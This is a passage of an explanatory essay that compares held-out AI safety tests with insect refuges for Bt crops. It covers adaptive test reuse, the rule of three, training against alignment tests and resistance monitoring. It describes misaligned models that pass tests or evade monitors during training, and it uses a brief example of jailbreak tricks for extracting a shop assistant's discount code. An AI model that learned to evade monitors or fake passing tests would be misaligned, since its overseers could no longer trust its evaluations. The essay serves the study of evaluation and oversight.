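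Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, looked at individual upgrades. A language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest cover, in runs of 200 rounds, and the experimenters used the same 2,000 test items throughout each run to decide which changes to keep. When they always kept the best scorer, nearly 20 percent of the upgrades were no improvement on separate data. They then tried a stricter rule, which returned only the decision and required more evidence as the search went on. It let through no false upgrades in 30 runs, and the final programs were about as good.

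That doesn't show how much harm adaptive reuse did. A standard correction for the number of comparisons, which ignores adaptive reuse, also let through no false upgrades, but it rejected so many real ones that the programs improved by 2.35 points instead of about 7. Even when the experimenters kept every best scorer, the final test score overstated the total gain by less than half a point.

Widely used benchmarks have also generally worn out more slowly than the worst case allows. Bertran and colleagues think this is because good strategies are short. A short strategy can't hold much information about particular test items. They had one AI agent's strategy summarised in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had never seen the test data. The fresh agent matched the original at 38 of 41 stages.

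The protection fails when someone tries hard enough to raise the score. When agents had direct access to the test items and were told to maximise the score by any means, they overfitted badly at 38 of 102 stages, and the gains from overfitting disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short summary. Safety testing may resemble this case more than ordinary benchmarking does, because developers have strong reasons to make a particular failure disappear before release.

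### No failures in n trials

Accuracy on a filter test might be 80 or 90 percent, but a safety test often looks for a failure that should almost never happen. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after n trials with no failures, a failure rate as high as about 3/n is still consistent with the result at the usual 95 percent confidence, which is known as the rule of three.

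AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 items. A model that refuses all of them could still fail on about 0.57 percent of such requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At a failure rate of 0.57 percent, a million such requests would produce about 5,700 failures.

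A clean test result is weaker evidence against rare failures than against common ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the possibility that a model fails once in 1,000 prompts with the possibility that it fails once in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. The same test is informative about a failure rate of 1 percent, which 299 clean trials are enough to make implausible. Kaur therefore objects to calling safety benchmarks worthless, because they can support claims about common failures, and evaluators can calculate beforehand how common those failures have to be.

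Better attacks help more than longer lists of prompts. Suppose a red team's campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. In Kaur's illustrative figures, one failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 failure. If the campaign would succeed equally often against both kinds of model, its result gives no evidence about safety, however high its success rate.

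The rule of three also requires trials that are independent and were not used in training. The furniture shop's twenty messages met neither condition. They used only two tricks, so they were closer to two independent trials than to twenty.

### A test saved for the end of training

Developers can also use tests to choose which model to release. In 2025 Matt MacDermott used an example to distinguish two ways of doing this. In his example, developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what they intend, but only 10 percent of the ideas work. They also have a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail.

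Suppose developers save the test for the end of training, discard any model that fails and start again with another idea picked at random. Out of 1,000 such runs, 100 would give aligned models, of which 90 pass. The other 900 would give misaligned models, of which 90 also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, so testing has raised the probability of an aligned model from 10 to 50 percent. Since 18 percent of runs pass, the developers need between five and six runs on average to get a model that passes.

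Now suppose they train against the test, so that the training program adjusts a model whenever it fails. MacDermott assumes that a small change to a misaligned model's internal numbers is enough to make it pass while still misaligned. Training will probably find that change before it makes the model aligned. Nearly all the models then pass, but still only about 10 percent are aligned. MacDermott doesn't present this half of the example as a theorem, because the outcome depends on the path training takes.

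The 50 percent figure depends on each new run being an independent draw, which replies to the example questioned. Ideas for alignment tend to come from the same small community and may all fail for the same reason. In an extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. A model that passes on the first run still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If one run failed before it, the chance is 10 percent, and after two failures it is about 1 percent. More generally, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that each failure should lower the developers' estimate of how good their ideas are.

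The starting rate could also be much lower than 10 percent. MacDermott accepts that if only 1 percent of models are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, then a model that passes has a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Several tests would help if their errors were independent. In the original example, passing a second test of the same quality would then raise the chance that the model is aligned from 50 to 90 percent.

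The most serious objection to a reserved test is that selection is itself a form of optimisation. A post on the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic warns that trial and error with the same tests will start to create selection pressure that undermines them. Strictly random retries avoid this problem, since the hundredth model to pass is as likely to be aligned as the first. But after a failure, developers keep whatever seemed to bring a model closer to passing, and over many rounds this favours methods that produce passing models, aligned or not. As with the coin-tossing filters, the damage begins when a score influences what comes next. Trial and error is still much cruder than training, which makes a great many small adjustments, so it should wear a test out more slowly, though how much more slowly is an empirical question.

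Holding a test back isn't always better than training on it. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that the odds of alignment after a pass are the odds before the test multiplied by how much likelier aligned models are to pass. Training on the test lowers that multiplier but may raise the starting odds. In MacDermott's example, if training on the test made 60 percent of models aligned, it would beat holding the test back, even though the test would then reveal nothing. Cost matters too. At the reply's hypothetical price of 10 billion dollars per training run, five or six runs would cost 50 to 60 billion.

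### Failures the test never sampled

All of these guarantees apply only to the distribution the test items came from. Hoeffding's inequality, Thresholdout and the Ladder keep a score close to what the system would achieve on more items of the same kind, and the rule of three limits the failure rate among such items. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is unusually careful about this restriction. It reports no false alarms when checking an evaluation procedure on 20 components, gives 13.9 percent as the upper limit for the false-alarm rate, and adds that this limit isn't guaranteed for kinds of component outside the sample.

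Kaur treats sample size as only one of three requirements. The test inputs must also resemble those in real use, and passing must reflect a general property of the model instead of familiarity with one kind of prompt. Matching real use is hard when people are attacking the system, because attackers drop the tricks that fail and spread the ones that work. The mix of messages can therefore change after release, partly in response to the defences that passed the test.

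Suppose the furniture shop now tests its assistant on 1,000 secret messages that use the manager and story tricks, and the assistant handles all of them correctly. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate for such messages. If 1 percent of real messages ask for a poem that spells out the code, and the assistant always writes it, its failure rate in use is at least 1 percent. If the assistant also passed 100,000 tests with the same two tricks, the limit would fall to 0.003 percent, but the failure rate in use would still be at least 1 percent.

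## Which parts of the two mechanisms correspond

Whether the refuge adds anything to the statistical case for held-out tests depends on whether some part of AI development does what the refuge's moths do. There are at least three ways to pair up the parts:

| Insects | Toxin | Refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Attack methods | A system's defence | Systems without the defence |
| Variants of a model in training | A monitor's penalty | The share of training without the penalty |
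| Developers' methods | Selection by test scores | The unused test |

### What moths from a refuge have to do

*Resistance Evolution to Bt Crops* (Dalecky, Ponsard and colleagues, 2006) describes the refuge strategy as a way of purging resistance alleles. When resistant moths from the Bt field mate with susceptible moths from the refuge, their offspring carry only one copy of the resistance allele (RS), and the toxin can kill them. If moths mate before leaving the field where they hatched, moths with two copies (RR) pair with each other and have RR offspring, which the toxin can't kill.

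To see how often that happens, the team released 8,788 young European corn borer moths in four cornfields that had almost no borers. The team had raised the moths on wheat, which gave the males' sperm a chemical signature that distinguished it from wild males' sperm. The released females mated with whichever males were around. In a later experiment, the team placed 747 virgin females on cornstalks at dusk. On average, 18 percent mated nearby that night, with a range of about 5 to 57 percent between releases.

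A more recent review, *Critical Facets of European Corn Borer Adult Movement Ecology*, estimates that about 90 percent of the moths leave the field where they hatched, most of them before reproducing. Genetic surveys can't show whether mating is random, because they have usually been able to detect only large departures from randomness, according to *Impact of violated high-dose refuge assumptions on evolution of Bt resistance*.

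To be a convincing match, held-out tests therefore need counterparts to three parts of the refuge strategy. Insects live in an area protected from the toxin, they leave it and mate with insects that survived the toxin, and the toxin kills the offspring.

### Attack methods as insects

The comparison holds at first if the insects are attack methods and the toxin is a chatbot's defence. People stop using attacks that the defence blocks and copy the ones that still work, so after a while the defence misses most of the attacks in circulation.

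The refuge would have to be a group of real systems without the defence, where the old tricks still succeed. Some attackers would attack those systems and have less reason to look for new tricks. The drawback is that the unprotected systems would be harmed, much as farmers lose some refuge corn to borers.

But the old tricks would not dilute the new ones. Suppose someone sends the furniture shop's assistant a message that combines the manager story with the request for a poem spelling out the discount code. The assistant refuses because it has learned to refuse anything about a manager. The message is like an RS caterpillar, which dies because of the susceptibility gene it inherited from one parent. But unlike a moth, which can't discard half its genes, the sender can cut the manager story and ask for the poem alone.

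Nobody outside the test uses the held-out attacks, so they don't compete with new attacks or reduce demand for them.

### Variants of a model as insects

A monitor is a classifier, probe or second model that scores outputs or internal states for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose developers reduce the reward in training whenever a monitor catches misbehaviour, but omit this penalty from a share f of the training. Variants of the model's behaviour then correspond to the insects. Misbehaviour that the monitor catches corresponds to susceptible insects, and misbehaviour that it misses corresponds to resistant ones. The unpenalised share lets some catchable misbehaviour persist, in the hope that the monitor will still be able to catch it.

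This pairing deserves a proper test because here the refuge would change the system as well as measure it. The one-gene refuge model can provide a rough test. Variants that evade the monitor survive everywhere, while those it catches survive only in the refuge share f. Without mating, the ratio of evading to caught variants therefore grows by a factor of 1/f each round. A fully dominant resistance allele spreads at the same rate while it is rare, since its growth factor, 1 + h(1 − f)/f, equals 1/f when h = 1.

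With f = 0.2, the ratio of evading variants to caught ones grows fivefold each round. Evading variants that start at 0.001 of the total make up 2.4 percent after two rounds, 38 percent after four and 76 percent after five. With the same refuge, a recessive resistance allele takes 258 generations to pass a frequency of one half, because mating keeps putting copies of it into RS insects, which are susceptible to Bt. Nothing comparable turns an evading variant back into one the monitor catches.

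A second monitor, like a second way of killing insects, might not solve the problem. *Landscape configurations of refuge areas that delay the evolution of resistance*, a simulation study of Bt sugarcane, reports that resistance developed readily when the genes for it were dominant, even if the crop killed insects in two different ways.

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast for any real training run. A model in training isn't a population, but the mathematics overlaps. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) points out that drawing a random individual from a population is equivalent to drawing an action from a learner's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action. A type that makes up 20 percent of the population corresponds to an action that the learner has a 20 percent chance of choosing.

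Evolutionary theorists describe such populations with the replicator equation, in which a type grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some learning rules follow this equation as their steps become very small. Ordinary gradient ascent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in the direction that raises reward fastest, does not follow it exactly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the difference for a model treated as a mixture of behaviours.

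The difference matters for the size of the refuge. Suppose a training episode earns a reward of 1 if it isn't penalized and 0 if it is. Evading variants then earn 1 on average, and caught variants earn f. The table shows how long evading variants, or a recessive resistance allele, take to rise from a frequency of 0.001 to above one half. The exponential update is a standard step-by-step form of the replicator equation given in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), and both learning rules use a step size of 1.

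| How the variants grow | 5% refuge | 20% refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without mating | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
| Exponential update | 8 steps | 9 steps |
| Plain gradient ascent | about 540 steps | about 640 steps |
| Insects with recessive resistance | 59 generations | 258 generations |

The rows use different units of time, so only the relative change from left to right can be compared between them. With the larger refuge, recessive resistance takes more than four times as long, but the time under either learning rule increases by less than a fifth. Survival multiplies from one generation to the next, whereas the learning rules depend on the difference between the rewards, which falls only from 0.95 to 0.8.

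Under plain gradient ascent, a rare behaviour grows slowly at first because its rarity both makes the update smaller and reduces the effect of a given update on its share. While the evading share w is small, it grows by about 2(1 − f)w² per step. The frequency of a recessive allele also typically grows in proportion to its square, but here the square does not come from mating.

In gradient training, unlike in an insect population, all the variants share one set of weights, so an update from an unpenalised episode also changes what the model does in penalised ones. This resembles insects moving out of the refuge, but nothing ensures that it makes misbehaviour easier to catch. Training can also build an evasive behaviour step by step, whereas a resistance allele has to arise by chance before selection can favour it.

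The calculation also leaves out well-behaved variants, which are what developers want and which survive the penalty too. If they start at 10 percent and evading variants at 0.1 percent, both grow at the expense of the caught ones, and the well-behaved variants stay a hundred times as common as the evading ones. If evading brought 10 percent more growth per round than behaving well, evading variants would catch up in about 48 rounds. Much therefore depends on whether undetected misbehaviour earns more reward than good behaviour, and a refuge doesn't change that.

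### Developers' methods as insects

The remaining possibility is that the insects correspond to developers' methods, such as a training recipe, an instruction's wording or a filter's setting. Developers keep the methods that score well and copy them from one project to the next. Methods that raise the score without making the system safer spread along with the useful ones. This describes adaptive reuse quite accurately.

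The analogy fails at the refuge, because a held-out test does not keep any methods in use the way a refuge keeps insects alive. A real refuge would require a company to keep using some methods regardless of their scores and mix them back into its main systems. That is a different proposal from holding out tests, and the mixing might not remove the bad methods. In Gallego's experiment with graphics programs, a special fast route for one measured value was enough for a high score. Adding ordinary code elsewhere in the program would not cancel that gain, so the trick is closer to a dominant allele than to a recessive one.

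If developers run the reserved test and reject the methods that fail it, the test corresponds to a second toxin. It is effective at first because nobody has yet selected methods for passing it. Each further use makes it less effective, as would happen with a new toxin that farmers had held in reserve.

### A refuge must be close and a held-out test must be separate

The insects in a refuge are useful only if they leave it, so the EPA requires most separate refuges for moth pests of corn to be within half a mile of the Bt crop, and those for the corn rootworm, a beetle, to be next to it or inside it. By contrast, mixing held-out test items into the training data, as seed companies mix refuge seed into bags of Bt corn, would invalidate the test.

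A held-out set works only if its items, its scores and the lessons people draw from them stay out of development. Better separation protects the test, but it would make a refuge useless because the refuge's susceptible insects have to mate with resistant ones from the Bt crop.

A refuge also delays resistance, whereas a held-out test only reveals its counterpart in an AI system. *Towards evolutionary predictions* (Wortel, Agashe and colleagues, 2022) defines evolutionary control as the alteration of an evolutionary process for a particular purpose, and a refuge is an example. If farmers stop planting refuges, resistance usually arrives sooner. Developers who never run a held-out test release the same system they would have released anyway, but they know less about it.

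### Resistance monitoring is a closer match

A held-out test has much more in common with monitoring pests for resistance than with planting a refuge, because the test and the monitoring both measure a problem without preventing it. Companies that sell Bt crops in the United States must check every year whether pests are becoming resistant. They collect insects for testing and investigate reports of unexpected damage.

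The tests need a baseline. *Industry Perspectives on Insect Resistance Monitoring for Transgenic Insect-Protected Crops* (2020), from the industry committee IRAC, recommends measuring wild insects' susceptibility before a new crop is widely used. Laboratories also keep colonies of susceptible insects that are never exposed to the toxin, so that they can test these and wild insects under the same conditions. An AI developer could similarly keep an old model unchanged and rerun the reserved test on it. If the old model's score changed by more than chance would explain, something about the testing must have changed.

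Laboratory colonies can be poor baselines. EPA's *White Paper on Resistance in Lepidopteran Pests* (2018) reports results from 2013 in which a high concentration of the toxin Cry1F killed only 5 to 8 percent of laboratory corn earworms, compared with 27 to almost 100 percent in samples from the field. The supposedly susceptible laboratory insects were harder to kill, possibly because they had adapted over generations to laboratory food and conditions. In *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post-market environmental monitoring report*, their review for the European Food Safety Authority of monitoring in Spain, Messéan, Devos and colleagues (2026) advise using laboratory insects only to check that a test is working, and never to explain away a bad result from the field.

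A diagnostic dose is a toxin concentration that should stop nearly all susceptible larvae, so any that survive may be resistant. In the Spanish tests, the dose should have kept more than 99 percent of larvae from reaching their next growth stage. Among Mediterranean corn borers from Girona, it stopped 95.7 percent in 2022, 93.1 percent in 2023 and 91.8 percent in 2024. The company responsible did not regard the 2024 results as a sign of resistance. Messéan and colleagues could not rule out a real fall in susceptibility, although they also doubted that the dose had been set correctly.

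Diagnostic-dose tests are bad at detecting rare recessive resistance because the dose kills RS larvae along with SS ones. The white paper cites an estimate that when one insect in a thousand is resistant, a 95 percent chance of finding one takes a sample of more than 3,000, which matches the rule of three. If the resistance is recessive, R has already reached a frequency of about 3 percent when one insect in a thousand is resistant.

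An F2 screen finds hidden alleles by breeding from insects caught in the field:

1. Researchers mate a wild male and female, which carry four copies of the gene between them.
2. They let the offspring mate with each other.
3. They expose the grandchildren to the toxin.

If one of the four original copies was R, about 1 in 16 grandchildren will be RR and can survive, or about eight out of 128.

Lin, Oyediran and colleagues (2022), in *Resistance Allele Frequency to Cry1Ab and Vip3Aa20 in Helicoverpa zea*, used this method on corn earworms from four southeastern US states, usually testing 128 larvae per family. They had to mate the moths in groups, which makes the count of original gene copies less certain. They estimated the frequency of resistance alleles for the toxin Cry1Ab at 0.256. For Vip3Aa20, none of 101 families carried an allele that let larvae survive on the corn itself, which put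 the upper limit for such alleles at 0.0073. The rule of three gives almost the same limit, since 101 families represent about 404 gene copies and 3/404 is 0.0074.

This kind of screen takes a lot of labour. *First detection of a Sesamia nonagrioides resistance allele to Bt maize* reports a Spanish screen in which researchers set up 385 pairs of Mediterranean corn borers, and only 137 produced enough grandchildren to test. An AI evaluator could try something similar by training a copy of a model further to see whether a hidden behaviour comes out easily.

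Sentinel plots test Bt crops in the field. Researchers plant a Bt variety beside a nearly identical variety without the toxin and count the larvae that survive on each. If there are 10 live larvae per 100 ears of Bt corn and 100 per 100 ears of ordinary corn, the ratio of Bt survivors to ordinary survivors is 0.1. The count on ordinary corn shows how many insects were present, so researchers don't mistake a year with few insects for a year when the toxin worked well. The AI equivalent would be to run the same realistic tasks with and without a safeguard.

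*Extended Sentinel Monitoring of Helicoverpa zea Resistance to Cry and Vip3Aa Toxins* (Dively, Kuhar and colleagues, 2023) reports 146 such trials in the United States and Canada. At many sites, more corn earworms survived in the ears of corn with older Bt toxins than in ordinary ears. The method is less good at measuring the genetics, since the estimated frequency of resistance alleles for Cry1Ab was 0.465 if resistance was assumed to be dominant and 0.995 if it was assumed to be recessive.

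Sentinel plots have caught resistance that routine laboratory tests missed. *Sweet Corn Sentinel Monitoring for Lepidopteran Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Toxins* (2021) reports that the required tests had found no significant change in corn earworms even though resistance was already causing problems in the field. Smith, Farhan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in Canada in *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer*. Companies had mostly collected borers in regions where corn and Bt varieties were common, but resistance appeared where corn was relatively scarce. Raising colonies from a few wild larvae had probably also eliminated many resistant insects before testing.

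The European programme likewise monitors the areas where theory predicts the most risk. *Monitoring Insect Resistance to Bt Maize in the European Union* describes focusing on areas where more than 60 percent of the maize is Bt and the pests have at least two generations a year. This is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it would have missed the Canadian cases. A held-out set of AI tests has the same weakness if it covers only the failures its designers already expect.

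Finding resistance also does no good until someone acts on it. Under the rules the white paper reviews, the main countermeasures began only after companies had confirmed resistance that was already damaging crops. By then, more than half of the insects might be resistant. EPA considered an earlier trigger, when 1 to 6 percent were resistant. Before running a reserved test, AI developers could similarly decide what score would delay a release, while there is no result to argue about.

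Even this closer match is inexact in one respect. Caterpillars tested in a laboratory don't return to the field, and their results don't change the wild population, so researchers can use the same diagnostic dose every year. AI developers, however, change the system after seeing its score, which makes the same test less informative each time.

### Advice that carries over

Some of the advice about refuges also applies to AI tests, though often for a different reason. For example, evaluators should set aside held-out test items early, because an item that has already guided development can't become unseen again. Refuges should be planted early because a late one has to work against resistance that is already common. In both cases, waiting until problems are visible loses most of the benefit.

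The size of the reserve should depend on the risk. In the main US corn-growing region, EPA requires a 20 percent refuge for corn with one toxin against moth pests and 5 percent for corn with two or more (a pyramid). In cotton regions, where successive generations of corn earworm can be exposed to Bt toxins in both corn and cotton, it requires 50 and 20 percent. For an AI test, the number of held-out items matters more than their percentage of the total because, by the rule of three, ruling out rarer failures takes more trials without a failure.

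Several tests are better than one if they fail for different reasons. A pyramided Bt crop, which produces several toxins against the same pest, can fail through cross-resistance even if its toxins seemed independent. Similarly, training against one monitor may weaken another that developers had held out, an effect known as spillover. Evaluators therefore need to measure how much their tests' failures overlap, because tests with different names and designs aren't necessarily independent.

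Developers should also expect a reserve to wear out. They can record every decision that its scores have influenced and prepare a replacement before they need one. Wear is harder to notice in a test than in a toxin because a worn-out test still produces good scores. With Bt crops, IRAC reports that unexpected damage to the plants first revealed the cases of resistance it lists.

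## Controlled experiments with insect refuges

Entomologists have tested the refuge models on live insects. They take several populations from the same stock, give each a different refuge, let them breed, and measure how well each population survives the toxin.

### Bt broccoli in the field

Most of the early trials used the diamondback moth, whose caterpillars eat cabbage and its relatives, and a Bt broccoli that researchers at Cornell University had engineered as a test plant. The moths turn up in upstate New York every year but can't survive the winter there, so the researchers could release resistant moths outdoors without spreading resistance to the wild population.

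*Field tests on managing resistance to Bt-engineered plants* (Shelton, 2000) describes two field trials. In the first, the team released moths with a known frequency of resistance alleles onto four kinds of plot. One had only Bt broccoli and one had only ordinary broccoli. The other two were 20 percent ordinary broccoli, planted as a separate block in one and mixed among the Bt plants in the other. The separate refuge kept more susceptible larvae alive than the mixed one.

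Newswise's *Bt crops on trial* went further, reporting that the separate refuge was the most effective at suppressing the emergence of resistance. Shelton argued more cautiously from the larval counts that a separate refuge would lead to fewer RR offspring. The counts support the refuge theory's first claim, that ordinary plants keep susceptible insects alive, better than its last, that resistance then evolves more slowly. Science News reported that Fred Gould, who had reviewed the high-dose and refuge strategy in 1998, cautioned in a commentary in the same journal that the study was only a first step.

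### Refuge size in cages

A greenhouse lets researchers follow a closed population for longer. Tang, Collins and colleagues (2001), in *Greenhouse Tests on Resistance Management of Bt Transgenic Plants Using Refuge Strategies*, put diamondback moths with a resistance allele frequency of 0.007 into cages where refuge plants made up 0, 3.3, 10, 20 or 100 percent of the broccoli. After four generations, resistance had increased less in cages with larger refuges.

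The moths became most numerous in the cages with no refuge and in those with only refuge plants. The refuge-only result was expected, because ordinary broccoli doesn't kill caterpillars. The no-refuge result fits the prediction that a pest population without a refuge will become resistant and recover.

Four generations is a short time for comparing refuge sizes. If resistance was fully recessive, the one-gene model predicts that the frequency of its allele would rise in that time from 0.007 to about 0.019 with the smallest refuge, 0.009 with the 10 percent refuge and 0.008 with the 20 percent refuge. The experiment was therefore better suited to comparing some refuge with none than to choosing between 10 and 20 percent.

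The effect of a refuge is easier to see when resistance is more common at the start. In *Combining the high-dose/refuge strategy and self-limiting transgenic insects in resistance management*, Zhou, Alphey and colleagues (2018) started with 200 moths per cage and a resistance allele frequency of 15 percent. They were mainly testing whether releasing engineered males could help a refuge, but they also compared two refuge sizes by moving 10 or 20 percent of the eggs to food without toxin. After one generation, fully resistant insects were significantly rarer with the larger refuge.

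The one-gene model shows why the high starting frequency helped. It predicts that after one generation 8.6 percent of the insects would be RR with the smaller refuge and 4.8 percent with the larger one. From a starting frequency of 0.001, the allele would reach 0.00101 with the smaller refuge and 0.00100 with the larger one, a difference no cage experiment could detect. But a high starting frequency also makes the experiment skip the long period when resistance is rare, which is when a refuge is supposed to delay resistance most.

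In Zhou and colleagues' cages, resistance rose over three generations despite a 10 percent refuge. A growing share of the surviving insects came from the toxic food, even in cages where the researchers had released engineered males.

### Mixed and separate plants

In a second greenhouse test, Tang and colleagues compared a separate 20 percent refuge with a mixed one, starting from an allele frequency of 0.0125. They report that separating the plants markedly delayed resistance. *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*, however, concludes that neither this test nor the field trial gave direct evidence of faster resistance in mixtures.

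In Tang's test, the separate refuge did better than the mixture because it saved relatively more susceptible alleles. A susceptible caterpillar that crawls off an ordinary plant in a mixture is likely to land on a Bt plant and die, whereas in a separate block the neighbouring plants are mostly safe to eat. Mixing did not make resistance more dominant. In theory, it can raise dominance (h) when RS caterpillars move between plants, but in this test the RS caterpillars that left Bt plants never survived.

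The corn earworm behaves differently. In *A seed mixture increases dominance of resistance to Bt cotton*, Brévault, Tabashnik and Carrière (2015) grew Bt and ordinary cotton in a greenhouse and found that resistance was significantly more dominant in a mixture than in a block of Bt plants. More of the larvae in the mixture were on ordinary plants than would be expected by chance. Simulations using the survival rates from the experiment predicted that resistance would evolve 2 to 4.5 times as fast in the mixture.

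A laboratory test with artificial cotton bolls found no evidence that mixing Bt and ordinary seeds raised the dominance of resistance in the pink bollworm. A result from one pest is therefore a poor guide to whether seed mixtures are safe for another.

### Sprayed refuges

Insects eat refuge plants, but nobody had to bear that loss in the broccoli trials. According to *Managing Diamondback Moth* (1997), a study of cabbage in field cages, including a refuge may leave growers with less produce fit to sell. Many growers would rather spray the refuge with another insecticide.

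In the second field trial, which used broccoli, sprayed refuges preserved the moths' susceptibility to Bt less well than unsprayed refuges of the same size. An effective spray kills the susceptible moths that the refuge is meant to produce, so Shelton advised taking great care to ensure that enough of them survive.

Spraying can also kill the pest's natural enemies. In *Natural Enemies Delay Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014) kept diamondback moths on Bt broccoli for six generations, with a predatory ladybird in some cages. To start the population, they caged 300 susceptible moths with 100 that carried one allele for resistance to the Bt toxin Cry1Ac and 100 that carried one for resistance to the insecticide spinosad, so the initial frequency of each resistance allele was about 0.1.

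Resistance evolved significantly more slowly in cages with both ladybirds and an unsprayed refuge, and very few moths remained at the end. In cages with neither a refuge nor ladybirds, the caterpillars had stripped the Bt plants bare after four or five generations. In cages with ladybirds and a sprayed refuge, moth numbers also stayed low, but resistance to Cry1Ac rose significantly faster, which a grower would have missed by only counting caterpillars.

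### Pyramids under good and bad conditions

The main experimental support for pyramids also comes from diamondback moths on broccoli. *Transgenic plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance evolution* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2003) compared three ways of using the toxins Cry1Ac and Cry1C. Some cages had pyramided plants, which made both toxins. Others had a mosaic of plants that each made one toxin or the other. The rest had one kind of single-toxin plant followed by the other. The resistance alleles started at frequencies of about 0.10 for Cry1Ac and 0.20 for Cry1C.

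After 24 generations, resistance to the pyramided plants was significantly delayed compared with resistance to the single-toxin plants in the mosaic. The pyramid also did better than Cry1Ac when Cry1Ac was the first toxin in the sequence. This comparison doesn't show how long the whole sequence would last, because the second toxin only starts to lose effectiveness once growers switch to it.

An earlier conference report, *Plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2002), gives resistance allele frequencies for generation 18. The frequency of the Cry1Ac allele was above 0.5 in every mosaic and sequence cage. In the pyramid cages it averaged 0.22, and the Cry1C allele averaged 0.07. The report gives starting frequencies of 0.03 for Cry1Ac and 0.10 for Cry1C, both lower than in the published paper. The Cry1Ac allele's frequency in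 the pyramid cages had therefore risen sevenfold from the report's starting figure, or doubled from the paper's. The Cry1C allele had become rarer by either starting figure.

The high starting frequencies of the resistance alleles made this a hard test for a pyramid. Based on the published figures, about one insect in 2,500 would begin with two resistance alleles for each toxin, compared with one in a trillion if both alleles had started at a frequency of 0.001. The other conditions were close to ideal. Each toxin killed nearly all susceptible insects, resistance was recessive, there was no cross-resistance, the cages included refuges, and no single-toxin plants grew alongside the pyramid.

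The same team later changed the last of these conditions. *Concurrent use of transgenic plants expressing a single and two Bacillus thuringiensis genes* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues) reports that growing single-toxin plants at the same time sped up insects' adaptation to the pyramid. Insects resistant to one toxin can survive on the single-toxin plants, so their descendants need to acquire resistance only to the other. Shelton had already called for companies and regulators to phase out single-toxin crops in the long term in a 2003 Cornell press release, *Cornell entomologists demonstrate better insect control* (Seem, 2003).

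In *Evolution of Asian Corn Borer Resistance to Bt Toxins*, Wang, Quan and colleagues (2019) tested pyramids under nearly worst-case conditions. They fed corn borer larvae one or two toxins in artificial food for 14 generations, starting each of five strains with more than 20,000 larvae. There was no refuge, each toxin alone killed at most half of the larvae, the dominance of resistance (h) was above 0.8, and there was some cross-resistance.

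Two toxins did not consistently limit resistance better than one. By the end of the experiment, killing half of the larvae raised on Cry1Ab alone took 28 times the original concentration of that toxin. It took 32 times the original concentration for larvae raised on Cry1Ab with Cry1F, and 60 times for those raised on Cry1Ab with Cry1Ie. Combining Cry1Ab with Cry1F did slow resistance to Cry1F at first. At generation 6, that resistance was 240-fold in larvae raised on both toxins and 560-fold in those raised on Cry1F alone, but both later passed 800-fold.

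This is a useful warning against relying on the broccoli result where its conditions don't hold. It can't show which condition mattered most, because Wang and colleagues made four of the five unfavourable at once. The fifth still held, since no insects were exposed to single toxins and toxin pairs at the same time. It also doesn't show how much a refuge would have helped, since none of the strains had one.

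### Rootworms and a weak dose

A more direct test of refuges under poor conditions used the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat corn roots. None of the Bt toxins on sale against it reaches a high dose, and resistance isn't recessive. Deitloff, Dunbar and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of refuges on the evolution of resistance to transgenic corn*, divided one laboratory population into four strains, usually with 1,200 to 1,600 adults each, and bred them for 14 generations. They exposed three of the strains to Bt corn in nine of those generations:

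| Strain | Food during selection | Mates |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | Ordinary corn | Its own strain |
| No refuge | Bt corn | Its own strain |
| Seed blend | 90% Bt corn and 10% ordinary corn | Its own strain |
| Block refuge | Bt corn | Nine unselected adults for each survivor |

The strain without a refuge became resistant after three generations of selection. After four and seven generations, larvae from the seed blend developed on Bt corn about as well as larvae from the strain without a refuge, so the blend had not measurably delayed resistance. The block-refuge strain showed no clear adaptation at either point.

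The results after nine generations were less clear and depended on how resistance was measured. Both refuge strains were less resistant than the strain without a refuge when judged by the speed of larval development, and they did not differ from each other. When judged by survival to adulthood, the seed blend was no better than having no refuge, while the block-refuge strain was still statistically indistinguishable from the unselected strain. A refuge can therefore delay resistance even without a high dose, but in this experiment the delay depended on a large supply of susceptible mates.

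The researchers calculated the nine-to-one ratio from field data. For every beetle that survived on Bt corn, 36 survived on the same amount of ordinary corn. With four times as much Bt corn as ordinary corn, that gives four survivors from the Bt corn for every 36 from the refuge. The researchers kept the ratio fixed, but in a field it would shift towards the resistant beetles as more of them survived.

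The unselected adults also came from a strain that had never been exposed to the toxin. In a real refuge, resistant beetles also lay eggs, so resistance alleles build up there. The experimental block was therefore more like the unlimited untreated area in the earliest refuge models than a strip of refuge corn on a farm.

Mixing the adults every day also removed the problems of distance and timing. The review *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* reports that most adult rootworms move only about 40 metres a day, and that newly emerged females often mate near the plant they came from. Beetles also tend to emerge later from Bt corn. In a field, many survivors would mate with each other before any refuge beetle reached them.

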